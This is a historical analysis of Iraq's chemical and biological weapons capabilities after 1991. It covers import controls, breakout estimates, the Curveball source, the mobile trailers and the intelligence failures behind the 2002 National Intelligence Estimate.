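Iraqi managers knew how to hide chemical shipments. The Iraq Survey Group's *The Iraqi Industrial Committee* and the annexes published with it report that Tariq imported about 50 tons of a commercial pesticide a year, sometimes with false customs declarations. When the Indian company NEC repaired Tariq's chlorine plant, Tariq formed a committee with MIC staff and an intelligence representative to conceal the imports. Looters and fires destroyed many papers, so the ISG could have missed a small purchase of precursors, but a large one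 would have involved suppliers, middlemen and banks, and the investigators had traced much smaller orders for missile parts through all three.

### How quickly Iraq could have started again

The ISG judged that in March 2003 Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of sulfur mustard within three to six months. A former nerve agent expert said that Iraq could have made significant quantities of nerve agent within two years if it had imported the phosphorus precursors. The ISG concluded that Iraq had a breakout capability for mustard but not for nerve agents. Its standard was low, since it counted poor-quality, unstable agent made in an emergency for immediate use.

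Both estimates are rough. Iraqi experts' estimates for mustard ranged from a few days to six months, depending partly on how much the regime would improvise. The nerve agent figure came from one man. Iraq's chemical industry had also not recovered from the 1990s, and many plants were running at less than half capacity. Three months may therefore be too short even for mustard, though nothing suggests Iraq could not have made it.

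If the mustard estimate is roughly right, import controls were not stopping Iraq from making mustard by 2003. Iraq had the ingredients, the chemists and plants it could adapt, but it made none. The ISG's explanation was that Iraq wanted sanctions lifted or made ineffective, or feared attack if anyone discovered the weapons. The controls probably mattered more in the early 1990s, when raw materials and spare parts were scarce and Iraq's factories were decaying.

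The argument that controls denied Iraq weapons is stronger for nerve agents, because Iraq could not have made them in quantity without imports. But if Iraq never tried to buy the precursors, nobody knows whether the controls would have stopped it. The smugglers might have got them in, since drums of chemicals are easier to disguise than an air-defence radar. The controls did ensure that a nerve agent programme would have to begin with foreign orders, which somebody might notice perhaps two years before the programme produced a weapon. Iraq could have started making mustard agent without alerting any supplier.

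According to one disputed story, a shortage of precursors did block a request for chemical agent. The Iraq Survey Group's *Chemical Warfare and the Defense of Baghdad* reports that Saddam's son Uday sent the request in mid-March 2003, just before the invasion, through an intelligence official to Imad al-Ani, who had led Iraq's work on VX. Al-Ani stalled by asking for two weeks to study the idea, then replied that Iraqi factories could not make the agents and that the precursors were not in the country. The intelligence official later denied that Uday had contacted him. Even if the story is true, al-Ani was looking for a way to avoid the request, so the missing precursors may have been only an excuse.

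Arguments about what Saddam intended often cite another story. Huwaysh said that in 1999 Saddam asked him how long it would take to build a production line for chemical agents. Huwaysh consulted four officials and reported that mustard would take six months and that VX and sarin would take longer. Saddam never raised the matter again. In another interview, however, Huwaysh dated the question to 2001 or 2002. The Iraq Survey Group considered whether he had confused it with an episode in 1997, when he himself had reportedly asked how far the UN's destruction of equipment would limit what Iraq could make. A question from Saddam would be evidence that he was interested in producing chemical agents, though not that he had decided to, but the story would be very little evidence about Saddam if the question was really Huwaysh's.

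### The plan to make 1,000 chemicals at home

In September 1995, a month after Husayn Kamil's defection, Saddam created the Iraqi Industrial Committee to coordinate the country's industry. The committee drew up a list of about 1,000 chemicals that Iraq might make for itself, mainly for medicines and pesticides. Universities and state companies competed for research contracts worth about a million dinars (roughly $500) each. The higher education minister supported the work partly because, as he told Saddam, he had many skilled chemists with little to do.

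By late 2002 engineers had designed a plant that could make a year's supply of 100 of these chemicals on ten small production lines, each of which could switch between products with minor changes. Construction was due to begin west of Baghdad in March 2003, but the project stopped just before the war. None of the listed chemicals had reached commercial production.

The ISG found parts of the plan suspicious. A plant that can easily change products could switch to making precursors, and the last known director of the chemical weapons programme had recommended this type of plant in 1989 or 1990. Three of the listed chemicals had also featured in Iraq's research on VX. Al-Ani said he had not known about the plans to make two of them, and he thought those plans left no doubt that the regime meant to revive its work on the VX family of nerve agents. Other Iraqi scientists disagreed about whether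 one of the two had a legitimate use on any scale in Iraq, and the ISG could not establish why the committee had considered either of them strategic.

Al-Ani's opinion deserves some weight because he knew the old programme well, but he was inferring a purpose from a list. The Iraq Survey Group found nothing that connected the research to weapons, and noted that the three chemicals were a small part of what VX requires. The phosphorus compounds are the harder part, and none of the contracts Tariq won from the list involved phosphorus. Ghazi Faysal, a former director of Tariq, had told its researchers to avoid making compounds related to nerve agents because they might cause trouble with the UN. Huwaysh said he had even closed the company's research centre in Baghdad to make sure nobody did weapons research there. Both men had reason to present themselves as careful, but Tariq's scientists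 confirmed Faysal's instruction.

A former official of the higher education ministry said that Iraq needed the chemicals because it could not obtain them under sanctions after 1996, but sanctions restricted few of them. Delays, costs and uncertainty about UN approval may have made Iraqi officials want to avoid importing even the permitted ones. If the plan to make the chemicals in Iraq had succeeded, it would have weakened later import controls, which do not cover domestic production.

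### The equipment register

UN inspectors tagged dual-use chemical equipment throughout Iraq, and their rules required Iraq to track where each item was and how it was being used. The Iraq Survey Group pointed out that this monitoring also gave the regime a national control system for its important dual-use plants. If Saddam had decided to make chemical weapons, officials could have used the system to find suitable equipment and move it quickly.

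The ISG reported no case of anyone doing so. Inspectors could use the same records to find each item, so while they were in Iraq they had a good chance of noticing if a reactor went missing. The danger was greater between the end of 1998 and late 2002, when Iraq still had its inventory but nobody was checking the tags. The UN's list was also incomplete. After the war, the ISG found a process hall full of steel reaction vessels that Iraq had not declared at a drug factory in Samarra.

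A register of equipment is therefore most useful to inspectors who can visit at short notice. A government that has expelled its inspectors can still use the register they required to choose equipment to divert. This is a reason to plan in case inspections end, but hardly a reason to do without a register, because a government can always make its own list of the equipment it has.

### The intelligence service's laboratories

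The Iraqi Intelligence Service ran a network of secret laboratories from 1991 to 2003 and never declared them to the UN. The service used them to research and test chemicals and poisons, mainly for intelligence operations such as assassinations, and some of the tests were on human beings.

The ISG thought the closed network of laboratories would have been ideal for continuing weapons research or small-scale production, but it had no indication that anyone planned to use the network for a military programme. Some sources said the directorate responsible for the laboratories was planning to make several chemical agents, including mustard and sarin. The ISG found no evidence that it had made any.

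Investigators learned much less about these laboratories than about the factories. The regime had cleaned out many of the sites before the invasion, or looters had stripped them, and interviews with key intelligence officials produced very little. The lack of evidence that the laboratories made chemical agent is therefore only weak evidence that they didn't. Chemists in a few rooms could have made small amounts without leaving much trace, and import controls designed to catch large orders would have done little to stop them. But a military stockpile needs industrial plants and large supplies of precursors, and the ISG had better evidence about those.

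### The prewar estimate and the Musayyib depot

Early in 2002, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had 10 to 100 metric tons of chemical agent. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 raised the estimate to at least 100 tons and possibly as much as 500, "much of it added in the last year". It also stated that Iraq had resumed production of mustard, sarin, VX and a related nerve agent.

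According to the presidential commission's *Case Study*, the 100-ton figure came largely from gaps in Iraq's accounts and from estimates of what it could have made with missing precursors. The upper figure reflected practical limits such as the size of Iraq's stocks before the Gulf War and how much agent it could deliver. Neither number was based on a stockpile that anyone had seen or counted, and the NIE itself acknowledged that there was "little specific information" on the subject.

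The belief that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons came mainly from satellite pictures. From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material to and from about 11 ammunition depots. Some pictures showed Samarra-type trucks, distinctive tankers that had often accompanied chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. Analysts inferred from the tankers that the depots were moving chemical munitions. Because there were many such movements, they also inferred that Iraq had a large number of these munitions and must therefore have made more within the past year. All these inferences depended on the tankers being there to support chemical weapons.

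The ISG found no chemical weapons activity at the Musayyib depot, south of Baghdad, which had seemed to provide the strongest evidence of it. Analysts had seen a Samarra-type truck there, cargo trucks moving munitions, a separately guarded area, freshly graded soil and trenches that looked suitable for washing down contaminated vehicles. The ISG visited the site several times, interviewed Iraqis who had worked there and went through documents. The American agency that analyses satellite pictures later used these interviews to re-examine its images and concluded that the images showed ordinary maintenance and the movement of conventional munitions.

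The individual signs had innocent explanations too. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings about Iraq’s WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) cites a CIA review which found that Iraqi depots used the tankers to carry water. An Iraqi officer said units commonly dug the trenches for training, and documents and an interview showed that workers had graded the soil at a suspect site to prevent fires. The State Department's intelligence bureau had warned on 31 January 2003, in comments on a draft of Powell's Security Council speech, that the supposed decontamination vehicles were water trucks with legitimate uses, but Powell still cited Musayyib in the speech.

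Analysts had also been suspicious of Iraq's efforts to expand production of chlorine, which has uses in chemical weapons, because they believed UN-approved imports already met civilian needs. The ISG found a nationwide chlorine shortage and badly corroded plants. Production at Tariq had stopped months before the war. The NIE had also highlighted Iraqi attempts to buy precursors for nerve agents, although analysts could not definitely link any purchases to a weapons programme. The ISG later found no credible sign that Iraq had tried to buy them in large quantities.

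The agencies had reports from human sources that Iraq was making chemical weapons, but they rated none of these highly reliable and only six moderately reliable. One CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons had been "built on" confidence about biological ones.

### Old shells and rockets

The ISG could examine only part of Iraq's ammunition. Its specialists fully evaluated less than a quarter of one per cent of more than 10,000 weapons caches, and it estimated that they had visited about 10 per cent of the country's munitions by weight. In one annex the ISG nevertheless expressed "high confidence" that there were no chemical weapons in the Iraqi inventory, while in the main chapter it took the more defensible position that a few large caches might still turn up.

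Other evidence makes a large usable stockpile unlikely. By September 2004, coalition forces had destroyed about 243,000 tons of Iraqi munitions, with no known release of chemical agent. No Iraqi unit used chemical weapons during the invasion, even though the regime had little left to lose. The Iraq Survey Group found that the plan to defend Baghdad was conventional, with several defensive rings around the city. Many Iraqi generals assumed there was also a secret plan to use chemical weapons, but none could give details.

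From May 2004 the ISG recovered 53 old chemical munitions, all apparently made before the 1991 Gulf War. One was a sarin shell that insurgents had used in a roadside bomb near Baghdad airport, probably without knowing what it was. Another 41 were rockets from the Khamisiyah depot, where American troops had blown up bunkers in 1991 without realising that there were chemical weapons inside. By April 2006, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, coalition forces had recovered about 500 more filled and unfilled munitions, which were degraded and also dated from before the Gulf War.

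The New York Times reported in October 2014 that American troops had found far more, roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011, and that the US government had kept much of this secret. The newspaper identified 17 American service members and seven Iraqi police officers who had been exposed to nerve or mustard agents. These weapons, too, dated from before 1991, and many were corroded.

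The number of finds shows that the 1991 destruction and the UN's later work missed many weapons, and that some of those missing from Iraq's accounts did exist. The finds are not evidence of a revived programme, which would have involved newer munitions, a plant to fill them and purchases of precursors. Losing this many is less surprising given that Iraq used more than 100,000 chemical munitions in the 1980s. During the war with Iran, its forces moved tens of thousands of them up to a shifting front line, and the ISG thought that troops had abandoned or forgotten many there. Others became mixed with ordinary ammunition or survived botched attempts to destroy them.

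The ISG was less sure about 550 mustard-filled artillery shells that Iraq said it had lost. Most Iraqi officials said the shells had burned by accident on a trailer near Karbala after the Gulf War. Huwaysh said Saddam's Special Republican Guard still had all of them in early 2003, and that Iraq declared them shortly before the invasion. Other officials contradicted his account, and the ISG could not confirm it. If Huwaysh was right, Iraq had knowingly kept some usable chemical weapons, although 550 shells would have been less than 1 per cent of the 68,000 of this type that it reported filling.

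## Biological weapons: laboratory equipment and the suspected mobile plants

Import controls are least effective against biological weapons. A programme can begin with small amounts of material and with equipment that hospitals, drug factories and dairies also use. Above all, it needs people who know how to do the work, and import controls can't remove knowledge that is already in the country. The Iraq Survey Group said that biological weapons were technically the easiest of the banned weapons to develop. It thought Iraq's most important remaining asset after 1996 was its scientists' know-how.

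Controls broad enough to cover such equipment also hurt ordinary businesses. Dawn's *Working of dual-use sanctions* (2002) describes the Baghdad Dairy, a private company that had made milk, cheese and ice cream since 1958. Most of its equipment and many of its imported chemicals counted as potential dual-use goods. Its production manager said several production lines had shut for good. A manager in Saddam's Iraq had reason to blame sanctions for any problem, but dairies and weapons plants could use some of the same equipment.

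The biological entries in the Iraq Survey Group's (ISG's) list of suspect purchases are for medical and laboratory goods, and the ISG could not say whether any of the deals had broken sanctions. Iraqi buyers asked for sterilisers and freeze dryers for the health ministry, and an Indian firm offered a state drug company ten tons of a common antibiotic, which would have been useful in a hospital. Another entry is for a $5,000 kit of laboratory reagents. The ISG noted that the antibiotic can treat anthrax, so a stockpile would have made it easier for Iraq to use anthrax as a weapon. It conceded that sterilisers were not vital to a weapons programme, because there are other ways to sterilise equipment.

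### Al Hakam

Al Hakam was Iraq's main site for developing, making and storing biological weapons. While Iraq was hiding its biological programme from the UN, it presented Al Hakam as a civilian plant producing animal feed and a biological pesticide. The cover was convincing because the plant did work on the pesticide, and continued to until 1995. The ISG thought this work would have maintained useful skills, though it found no evidence that the regime intended it to.

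Iraq greatly expanded the plant between 1992 and 1994, while the embargo was in force and UN inspectors were in the country. It installed new production vessels, extended the water and electricity supplies, and put up large buildings for even bigger vessels. Iraq made the new vessels itself, so the embargo could not block them.

An old import record helped to expose the programme. The presidential commission's *Case Study* says that in early 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that in 1988 Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its small civilian biotechnology industry could have used. Iraq made a partial admission in July, and Husayn Kamil defected in August. Iraq eventually declared that it had made about 30,000 litres of biological agent before the Gulf War, whereas American agencies had thought it might have made up to 1,000. The inspectors needed four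 years to establish what the Al Hakam plant was for, and UNSCOM supervised its destruction in 1996.

The ISG judged that Iraq abandoned its existing biological programme in late 1995, when its economy was at its weakest, because discovery would have endangered its chances of sanctions relief. This is plausible, but by then Kamil was in Jordan talking to inspectors and the cover story for Al Hakam had collapsed, so Iraq had little left to protect. Exposure probably did as much as the hope of relief to end the programme.

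The ISG found no direct evidence that, after 1996, Iraq planned a new biological weapons programme or did any biological weapons work for military purposes. It also found that from the mid-1990s Saddam and his circle seem not to have discussed biological weapons at all, though they remained interested in chemical and nuclear ones. In January 1991 Saddam had personally authorised the use of biological weapons against Israel, Saudi Arabia and American forces. If he later lost interest in them, neither the controls nor the prospect of sanctions relief explains much of Iraq's restraint.

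Other questions remained besides the bombs missing from the accounts. An Iraqi official kept seed stocks, the stored cultures from which a programme could begin, until the ISG recovered them in 2003. The intelligence service's secret laboratories had also worked on biological agents until the mid-1990s, and the ISG could not establish the full scope of that work. Duelfer wrote in a March 2005 note to the final edition of the ISG's report that any future surprise would most likely be biological, because such work needs only small facilities and leaves few signs.

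### Two estimates of a restart

Two of the ISG's statements about Iraq's biological capability seem to contradict each other. The ISG said that Iraq could have re-established an elementary programme within a few weeks to a few months of deciding to, but also that it would have had great difficulty re-establishing an effective capability to produce biological agents.

The findings are compatible because they describe programmes of different sizes. Iraq could have run an elementary programme with its experienced scientists and the civilian equipment it already had. An effective capability on a military scale would probably have required a new plant to replace Al Hakam. Spare parts were scarce and expensive, maintenance had declined, and the water and power systems were deteriorating. Iraqi staff could not train abroad, and foreign technical help was almost impossible to get. A large project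 that needed special foreign equipment would also have attracted attention.

Iraq would have found a small programme easier to start in 2001 than in 1997, because the inspectors had gone and more money was coming in. The ISG didn't say in its summary how much agent either an "elementary" or an "effective" programme would have produced, so both estimates are hard to test.

Sanctions may therefore have limited the size of any programme Iraq could build, but they would not have stopped it from starting a small one. Iraq had an elementary breakout capability, with a shorter lead time than for mustard agent. The ISG found no sign that the regime was trying to use this capability and, as with mustard, import restrictions cannot explain why.

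### The Danish dryers

Spray dryers turn liquids into powder. Food and detergent makers use them, and a biological weapons programme can too. The ISG said it believed the Danish company Niro Atomizer had supplied Iraq with two very capable dryers, but it later withdrew its entry on the company. One of the dryers had been on the pesticide line at Al Hakam.

The ISG believed that this dryer had been destroyed along with the plant, but it could not confirm that one critical component had been destroyed. It said that if Iraq had kept the component, its engineers might have been able to copy it. The ISG listed this as a possible breach of sanctions, dated 2001.

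The 2001 date should have raised doubts, because Iraq could not have bought a dryer that year for Al Hakam, which was gone by the end of 1996. The sale had in fact taken place before sanctions. By the time Duelfer removed the entry, Niro had been on a published list of possible sanctions breakers for about half a year. An online edition of the Iraq Survey Group's report has a correction notice at the top, but copies of the original text are still online.

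The allegation grew out of a real sale. The equipment had a possible weapons use, one dryer had stood in a weapons plant, and nobody could account for one of its parts. These were fair reasons for inspectors to be interested in the dryer, but they did not show that Niro had done anything wrong. To judge that, the ISG needed to know when the sale took place and what rules applied at the time. The correction cleared Niro of breaking sanctions, but it did not withdraw the claim that one of the company's dryers had ended up at Al Hakam.

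In 2002 Iraq's State Company for Vegetable Oil invited bids for a detergent plant that included large spray dryers. The ISG also listed this as an attempt to obtain biotechnology, although a detergent plant would normally include a spray dryer.

### Curveball's story

The most important prewar claim about Iraq's biological weapons was that Iraq had built mobile plants to make them. This claim did not depend on imports. It came from an Iraqi chemical engineer who had gone to Germany and wanted asylum there. American intelligence began to receive reports from him in early 2000 and knew him by the codename Curveball.

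The Iraq Survey Group's *ISG Investigation of Iraq's Reported Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Capability* (2004) summarises Curveball's claims. He said that Iraq had built seven mobile units, one of which ran on rails, and had hidden them at six sites. Three had begun making agent, he said, and a real project to clean and treat seed for farmers served as cover. According to an American government paper published by USINFO (2003), production reportedly ran from Thursday night through Friday, when UN inspectors stayed away out of respect for the Muslim holy day. Curveball also said that he was present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers.

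The story was believable because Iraq had lost its large fixed plant at Al Hakam to inspectors, so a mobile replacement would have made sense. The Iraq Survey Group also learned that the idea had come up in 1987, when Amir al-Sa'adi, later Saddam's scientific adviser, suggested a transportable plant to Rihab Taha, who ran the work on bacteria. She rejected it in favour of the fixed plant that became Al Hakam. UNSCOM had also found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation".

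German intelligence questioned Curveball and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that handles human sources. The Germans would not let Americans question him, saying he would refuse to speak to them. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense HUMINT Service sent out almost 100 of his reports without trying to check whether he was reliable. Its officials told the presidential commission that they were only a "conduit" and that judging the information was the analysts' job. The analysts could check whether his story was consistent and technically possible, but not whether he had been where he said he was.

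American intelligence officials became increasingly certain. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had made biological agents, but said they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the head of the CIA, told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units. The following month the NIE stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. Nearly all of Curveball's reports had arrived by September 2001, so he supplied little new information that could explain the greater certainty of the two 2002 statements.

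The NIE attributed the claim about mobile plants to several sources. Besides Curveball, three people had mentioned such plants, but in only one report each. One of them later retracted his account. The DIA declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report, and within two months analysts were using it again. Powell relied on both this man and Curveball when he described the plants to the Security Council in February 2003.

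### The warnings

The first doubts about Curveball arose in May 2000, when an American official met him to arrange medical checks for signs of exposure to a biological agent. The checks were inconclusive. The official noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In early 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him.

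None of this showed that he was lying, and a source with a drinking problem can still have real information. But in 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite pictures of Djerf al-Nadaf, one of the sites in his account, showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took. American analysts set the problem aside and speculated that the wall might be a temporary structure meant to fool satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though the service was still inclined to believe much of what he said.

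The strongest warning about Curveball came in the autumn of 2002, when the chief of the CIA division that dealt with the Germans asked a German official over lunch for access to him. By the division chief's account, the official answered that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. He added that his service would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment. The division chief passed the remarks on but considered them "no big deal" because he assumed the CIA had plenty of other evidence.

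On 19 December a senior officer from his division argued with the CIA's leading analyst on Iraqi biological weapons about whether to trust the source. The analyst said the source's reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The officer replied that the corroboration showed only that the source had been to certain places, not that anyone made weapons there. The officer had the better argument, because an engineer who had worked on seed plants could describe their buildings accurately and still invent what was inside them. But the official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the expert on the case, and his written summary played down the doubts.

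The division chief said that he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, about Curveball before Powell's speech, and that he raised the matter with Tenet by telephone the night before it. McLaughlin did not remember any such warning, and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard some doubts, but less sure how much detail he had heard. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about them.

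### Checking the sites

After the invasion, ISG teams made six visits to Djerf al-Nadaf, one of the places Curveball had described. Iraq had built the wall there by 1997, when the mobile unit was supposedly at the site. The building had no doors at the ends where he had said vehicles went in, and its continuous metal walls showed no sign that doors had been removed. At a second site, the doorways were too low for trailers of the size he had described.

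The ISG identified nearly 90 people who might have known about the mobile plants and questioned more than 60 of them, all of whom denied that the plants existed. Some were evasive, and the denials alone would not prove much. But Curveball's supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began at his workplace. Travel records confirmed that he was out of Iraq at the time of the accident he said he had witnessed. The supposed designers of the mobile plants did not know who he was.

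By the end of October 2003, the analysts doing this work had told the head of the ISG that Curveball's reporting was "all false". CIA managers kept supporting him for some months. In March 2004 the Germans finally let the CIA question him, and he could not explain the wall. The CIA withdrew his reports in May and suggested that he had made up the story to get asylum.

The ISG could not check everything, because looters had destroyed one of the six sites and new staff at others knew nothing about the 1990s. Duelfer thought it possible, though very unlikely, that a mobile plant remained undiscovered. A small vehicle could nearly always be hidden somewhere, so the wall and the travel records matter more than the failure to find one.

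### The two trailers

In April and May 2003, coalition forces recovered two trailers in northern Iraq, fitted with tanks, pumps and compressors. On 28 May the CIA and the DIA published a paper describing them as plants for making biological weapons. The CIA called the first trailer "strikingly similar" to the descriptions given by its source Curveball, the chemical engineer. Curveball had also identified familiar components in photographs of the trailers. The agencies were citing the trailers as support for the same account they had used to interpret them.

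Iraqis at the Al Kindi research facility in Mosul, where the second trailer was found, said that the equipment produced hydrogen for weather balloons. Officials who briefed reporters said they had considered and rejected this explanation, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Iraqi trailers called strongest evidence of biological weapons*. Tests had found no biological agent, but the Washington Times (2003) quoted a suspicion that the Iraqis had thoroughly decontaminated the equipment. On that reasoning, a negative test could not count against the theory that the trailers were built to make biological weapons.

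Some of the government's own experts already disagreed. According to a declassified Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) report, nine technical experts inspected both trailers on 25 and 26 May and sent a summary of their findings on 27 May, the day before the paper came out. In 2006, The Washington Post interviewed people involved in the mission. One team member, quoted by CBS News, said it was clear to everyone within four hours that these were not biological laboratories. A DIA spokesman told the Post, in a story reprinted by The Spokesman-Review, that the agency had not suppressed the findings and that the ISG had used them.

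The ISG gives a less clear-cut account of an early examination by scientific experts, who concluded that the equipment was possibly suitable for making biological agents, or for chemical processes that might include producing hydrogen. If these were the same nine experts, they were more cautious in writing than they later remembered. By August, most of the DIA's engineering experts had come to favour the hydrogen explanation, according to OODA Loop (2003).

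The ISG concluded that Al Kindi almost certainly designed and built the trailers exclusively to make hydrogen. Artillery units of the Republican Guard, Saddam's elite troops, wanted the gas for weather balloons. The ISG found the equipment suitable for this purpose and impractical for producing biological weapons. It also had the original contract, test records and a letter asking for more time because a part had arrived late. These papers came from people connected with the project, who had an interest in an innocent explanation, but the delay matched the unfinished state of the second trailer. Al Kindi was still fitting out the trailers between May 2002 and March 2003, so they could not have been the units that Curveball said were operating in the late 1990s.

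According to a press report reposted by DefenceTalk, the CIA had also argued that Iraq would have declared the trailers to the UN if they were harmless. The ISG found that Al Kindi had listed a "production station" for hydrogen in its submission for Iraq's December 2002 declaration. Al Kindi's papers also included complaints from the Republican Guard, whose gunners had found the trailers too bulky and fragile to be properly mobile.

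## Why the intelligence agencies did not believe Iraq had disarmed

The American agencies' mistakes about the tubes, the ammunition depots and the mobile plants all went into the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of October 2002. An NIE is the agencies' most authoritative joint judgement on a subject, and in this one they stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The presidential commission that reviewed their work, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded in *Case Study* that almost the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq's missiles exceeded the UN's range limit.

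The commission did not blame the agencies for suspecting Iraq, because Saddam had used chemical weapons, hidden whole programmes and obstructed inspectors. But it found that in twelve years the agencies had produced no paper on the possibility that he had destroyed his weapons.

### An estimate written in three weeks

The agencies usually take several months over an NIE. On 9 September 2002, Senator Richard Durbin asked for this one to be published within three weeks. Officials might have started in July, when the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for an estimate that would have covered Iraq's weapons, but the CIA's congressional office never passed the request to the people who would have written it. The agencies then settled the text in one long meeting instead of several rounds. A committee of nuclear experts that could have examined the dispute over the tubes did not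 meet.

The officials and analysts who drafted the estimate thought more time would probably not have changed its main judgements, but the rush did affect its wording. The same officials had been preparing a public paper on Iraq's weapons for the White House since May, and when they tried to make the two documents match, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the estimate's key judgements.

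The public version of the agencies' paper sounded even more certain than the secret one. In the secret version, the agencies wrote, "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical agents. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that they dropped "We assess that" from the public version. They also left out the dissents of the State Department, the Energy Department and the Air Force.

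The agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. According to the broadcaster KSL, they also had high confidence that Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within a year of acquiring enough fissile material (uranium or plutonium). This last judgment was about what Iraq's engineers were able to do, but a hurried reader could easily have thought it described an existing programme.

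Readers had little experience of explicit confidence levels. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, found that analysts had made only limited use of them before the controversy over this estimate. The agencies admitted in the *Key Judgments* (2002), at the front of the estimate, that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of Iraq's programmes. But they did not admit until page 13 that they knew even less about the nuclear programme than before the Gulf War, and by then they had twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding it.

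Grouping the agencies together as "most agencies" also made the nuclear case look stronger than it was, because they accepted it for different reasons. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said they would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme without the tubes. The Energy Department did not rely on the tubes and accepted the conclusion on other grounds. If the CIA was right that those grounds were not enough, and the Energy Department was right about the tubes, the agencies had no adequate case.

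### The official inquiries

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on interviews with more than 200 people and some 45,000 pages of documents. The White House refused to show the committee the President's Daily Briefs, the short intelligence articles the president receives each morning. The Silberman-Robb commission, which reported in 2005, saw some of them. It found that they had the same faults as the NIE, but worse, with headlines that were sometimes more alarming than the text. The commission had no authority to investigate how politicians had used the intelligence.

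In Britain, a Committee of Privy Counsellors under Lord Butler published the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler report. The committee obtained a full list of the intelligence behind the government's assessments, including reports the agencies had rejected, and checked whether officials had evaluated it properly.

These inquiries had excellent access to what analysts had read and written. They had less evidence of why the analysts had found it convincing, and relied largely on the analysts' own accounts.

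### Losing the inspectors

Duelfer thought part of the trouble began in the 1990s, when American analysts came to depend on data from UN inspectors in Iraq. These data were more detailed than anything else the agencies received, and the agencies did not build channels of their own that would still work once inspections ended.

After 1998 the CIA had no source of its own in Iraq reporting on banned weapons. A senior policymaker told the Silberman-Robb commission that the agencies were "running on fumes". Britain had five human sources, none of whom claimed first-hand knowledge of the programmes, according to the political scientist Robert Jervis in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). Even a well-placed spy might have been wrong. Duelfer believed only six or seven senior officials knew of Saddam's decision to halt the programmes, and Saddam did not tell his generals that Iraq had no such weapons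 until late 2002.

To fill the gap in its intelligence, the United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and began photographing some ammunition depots regularly for the first time. Nobody made sure the analysts knew how much the coverage had grown. They saw more activity in the pictures and concluded that Iraq was doing more, but much of the apparent increase may have come from taking more pictures.

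The loss of the inspectors explains why the agencies knew little, but not why they grew more certain. Losing their best source of information should have made analysts less sure of their conclusions.

### The lesson of 1991

In November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer. Jervis argues that they overlearned the lesson. They were so determined not to miss another hidden programme that they tended to read too much into what they saw.

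An October 1997 assessment shows how hard it had become to reassure the agencies. Analysts thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that it had started, but said they could not be certain whether it had. Six years had passed since the war, so by that reasoning Iraq might have been almost finished.

In 1998, a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld also faulted the agencies for assuming that hostile countries could not adapt equipment sold for other purposes. Jervis thinks this criticism made analysts more willing to believe that Iraq could turn rocket tubes into centrifuges.

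American intelligence had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, which gave analysts a reason to distrust Iraq. But UN inspectors went on to uncover and dismantle that programme, so analysts also had a reason to trust inspections.

### Assumptions stacked on assumptions

The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the NIE suffered from "layering", meaning that analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. For example, if a conclusion depends on three steps, and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three are right is only about 51 per cent. An analyst who treats each step as settled before taking the next will still feel 80 per cent sure of the conclusion.

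The claim that Iraq had recently added to its chemical stockpile rested on a chain of inferences that started from tanker trucks in satellite pictures. One analyst told the Silberman-Robb commission that confidence about chemical weapons was built on confidence about biological ones. The chemical weapons analysts had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme, the analyst explained, but after Curveball's reports about biological weapons arrived, they reasoned that if Iraq was making and hiding those, it was probably doing the same with chemical ones.

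Jervis partly defends this step, because a government with one banned programme is more likely to have others, and several doubtful reports can together make a decent case. But the reports strengthen one another only if each has some independent chance of being true. The judgement about chemical weapons came to rest on Curveball's claims, so it could not also count as support for them.

Analysts often could not tell how many sources they had. The CIA described its informants so vaguely that several reports from one person could look like reports from several people. Allied services also exchanged intelligence without revealing where it came from, so services relying on the same informant could appear to confirm each other's conclusions.

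### A burden of proof turned around

The Security Council had made Iraq responsible for proving that it had disarmed. That rule was reasonable for deciding whether to lift sanctions but poor for estimating what weapons Iraq had. The Silberman-Robb commission found that analysts had still applied a similar standard, wanting proof that the weapons did not exist.

The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that they would have needed specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source to be persuaded that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Yet several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, and intelligence officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation. It is hard to see how any source could have met the analysts' standard if officers distrusted sources for saying that Iraq had disarmed.

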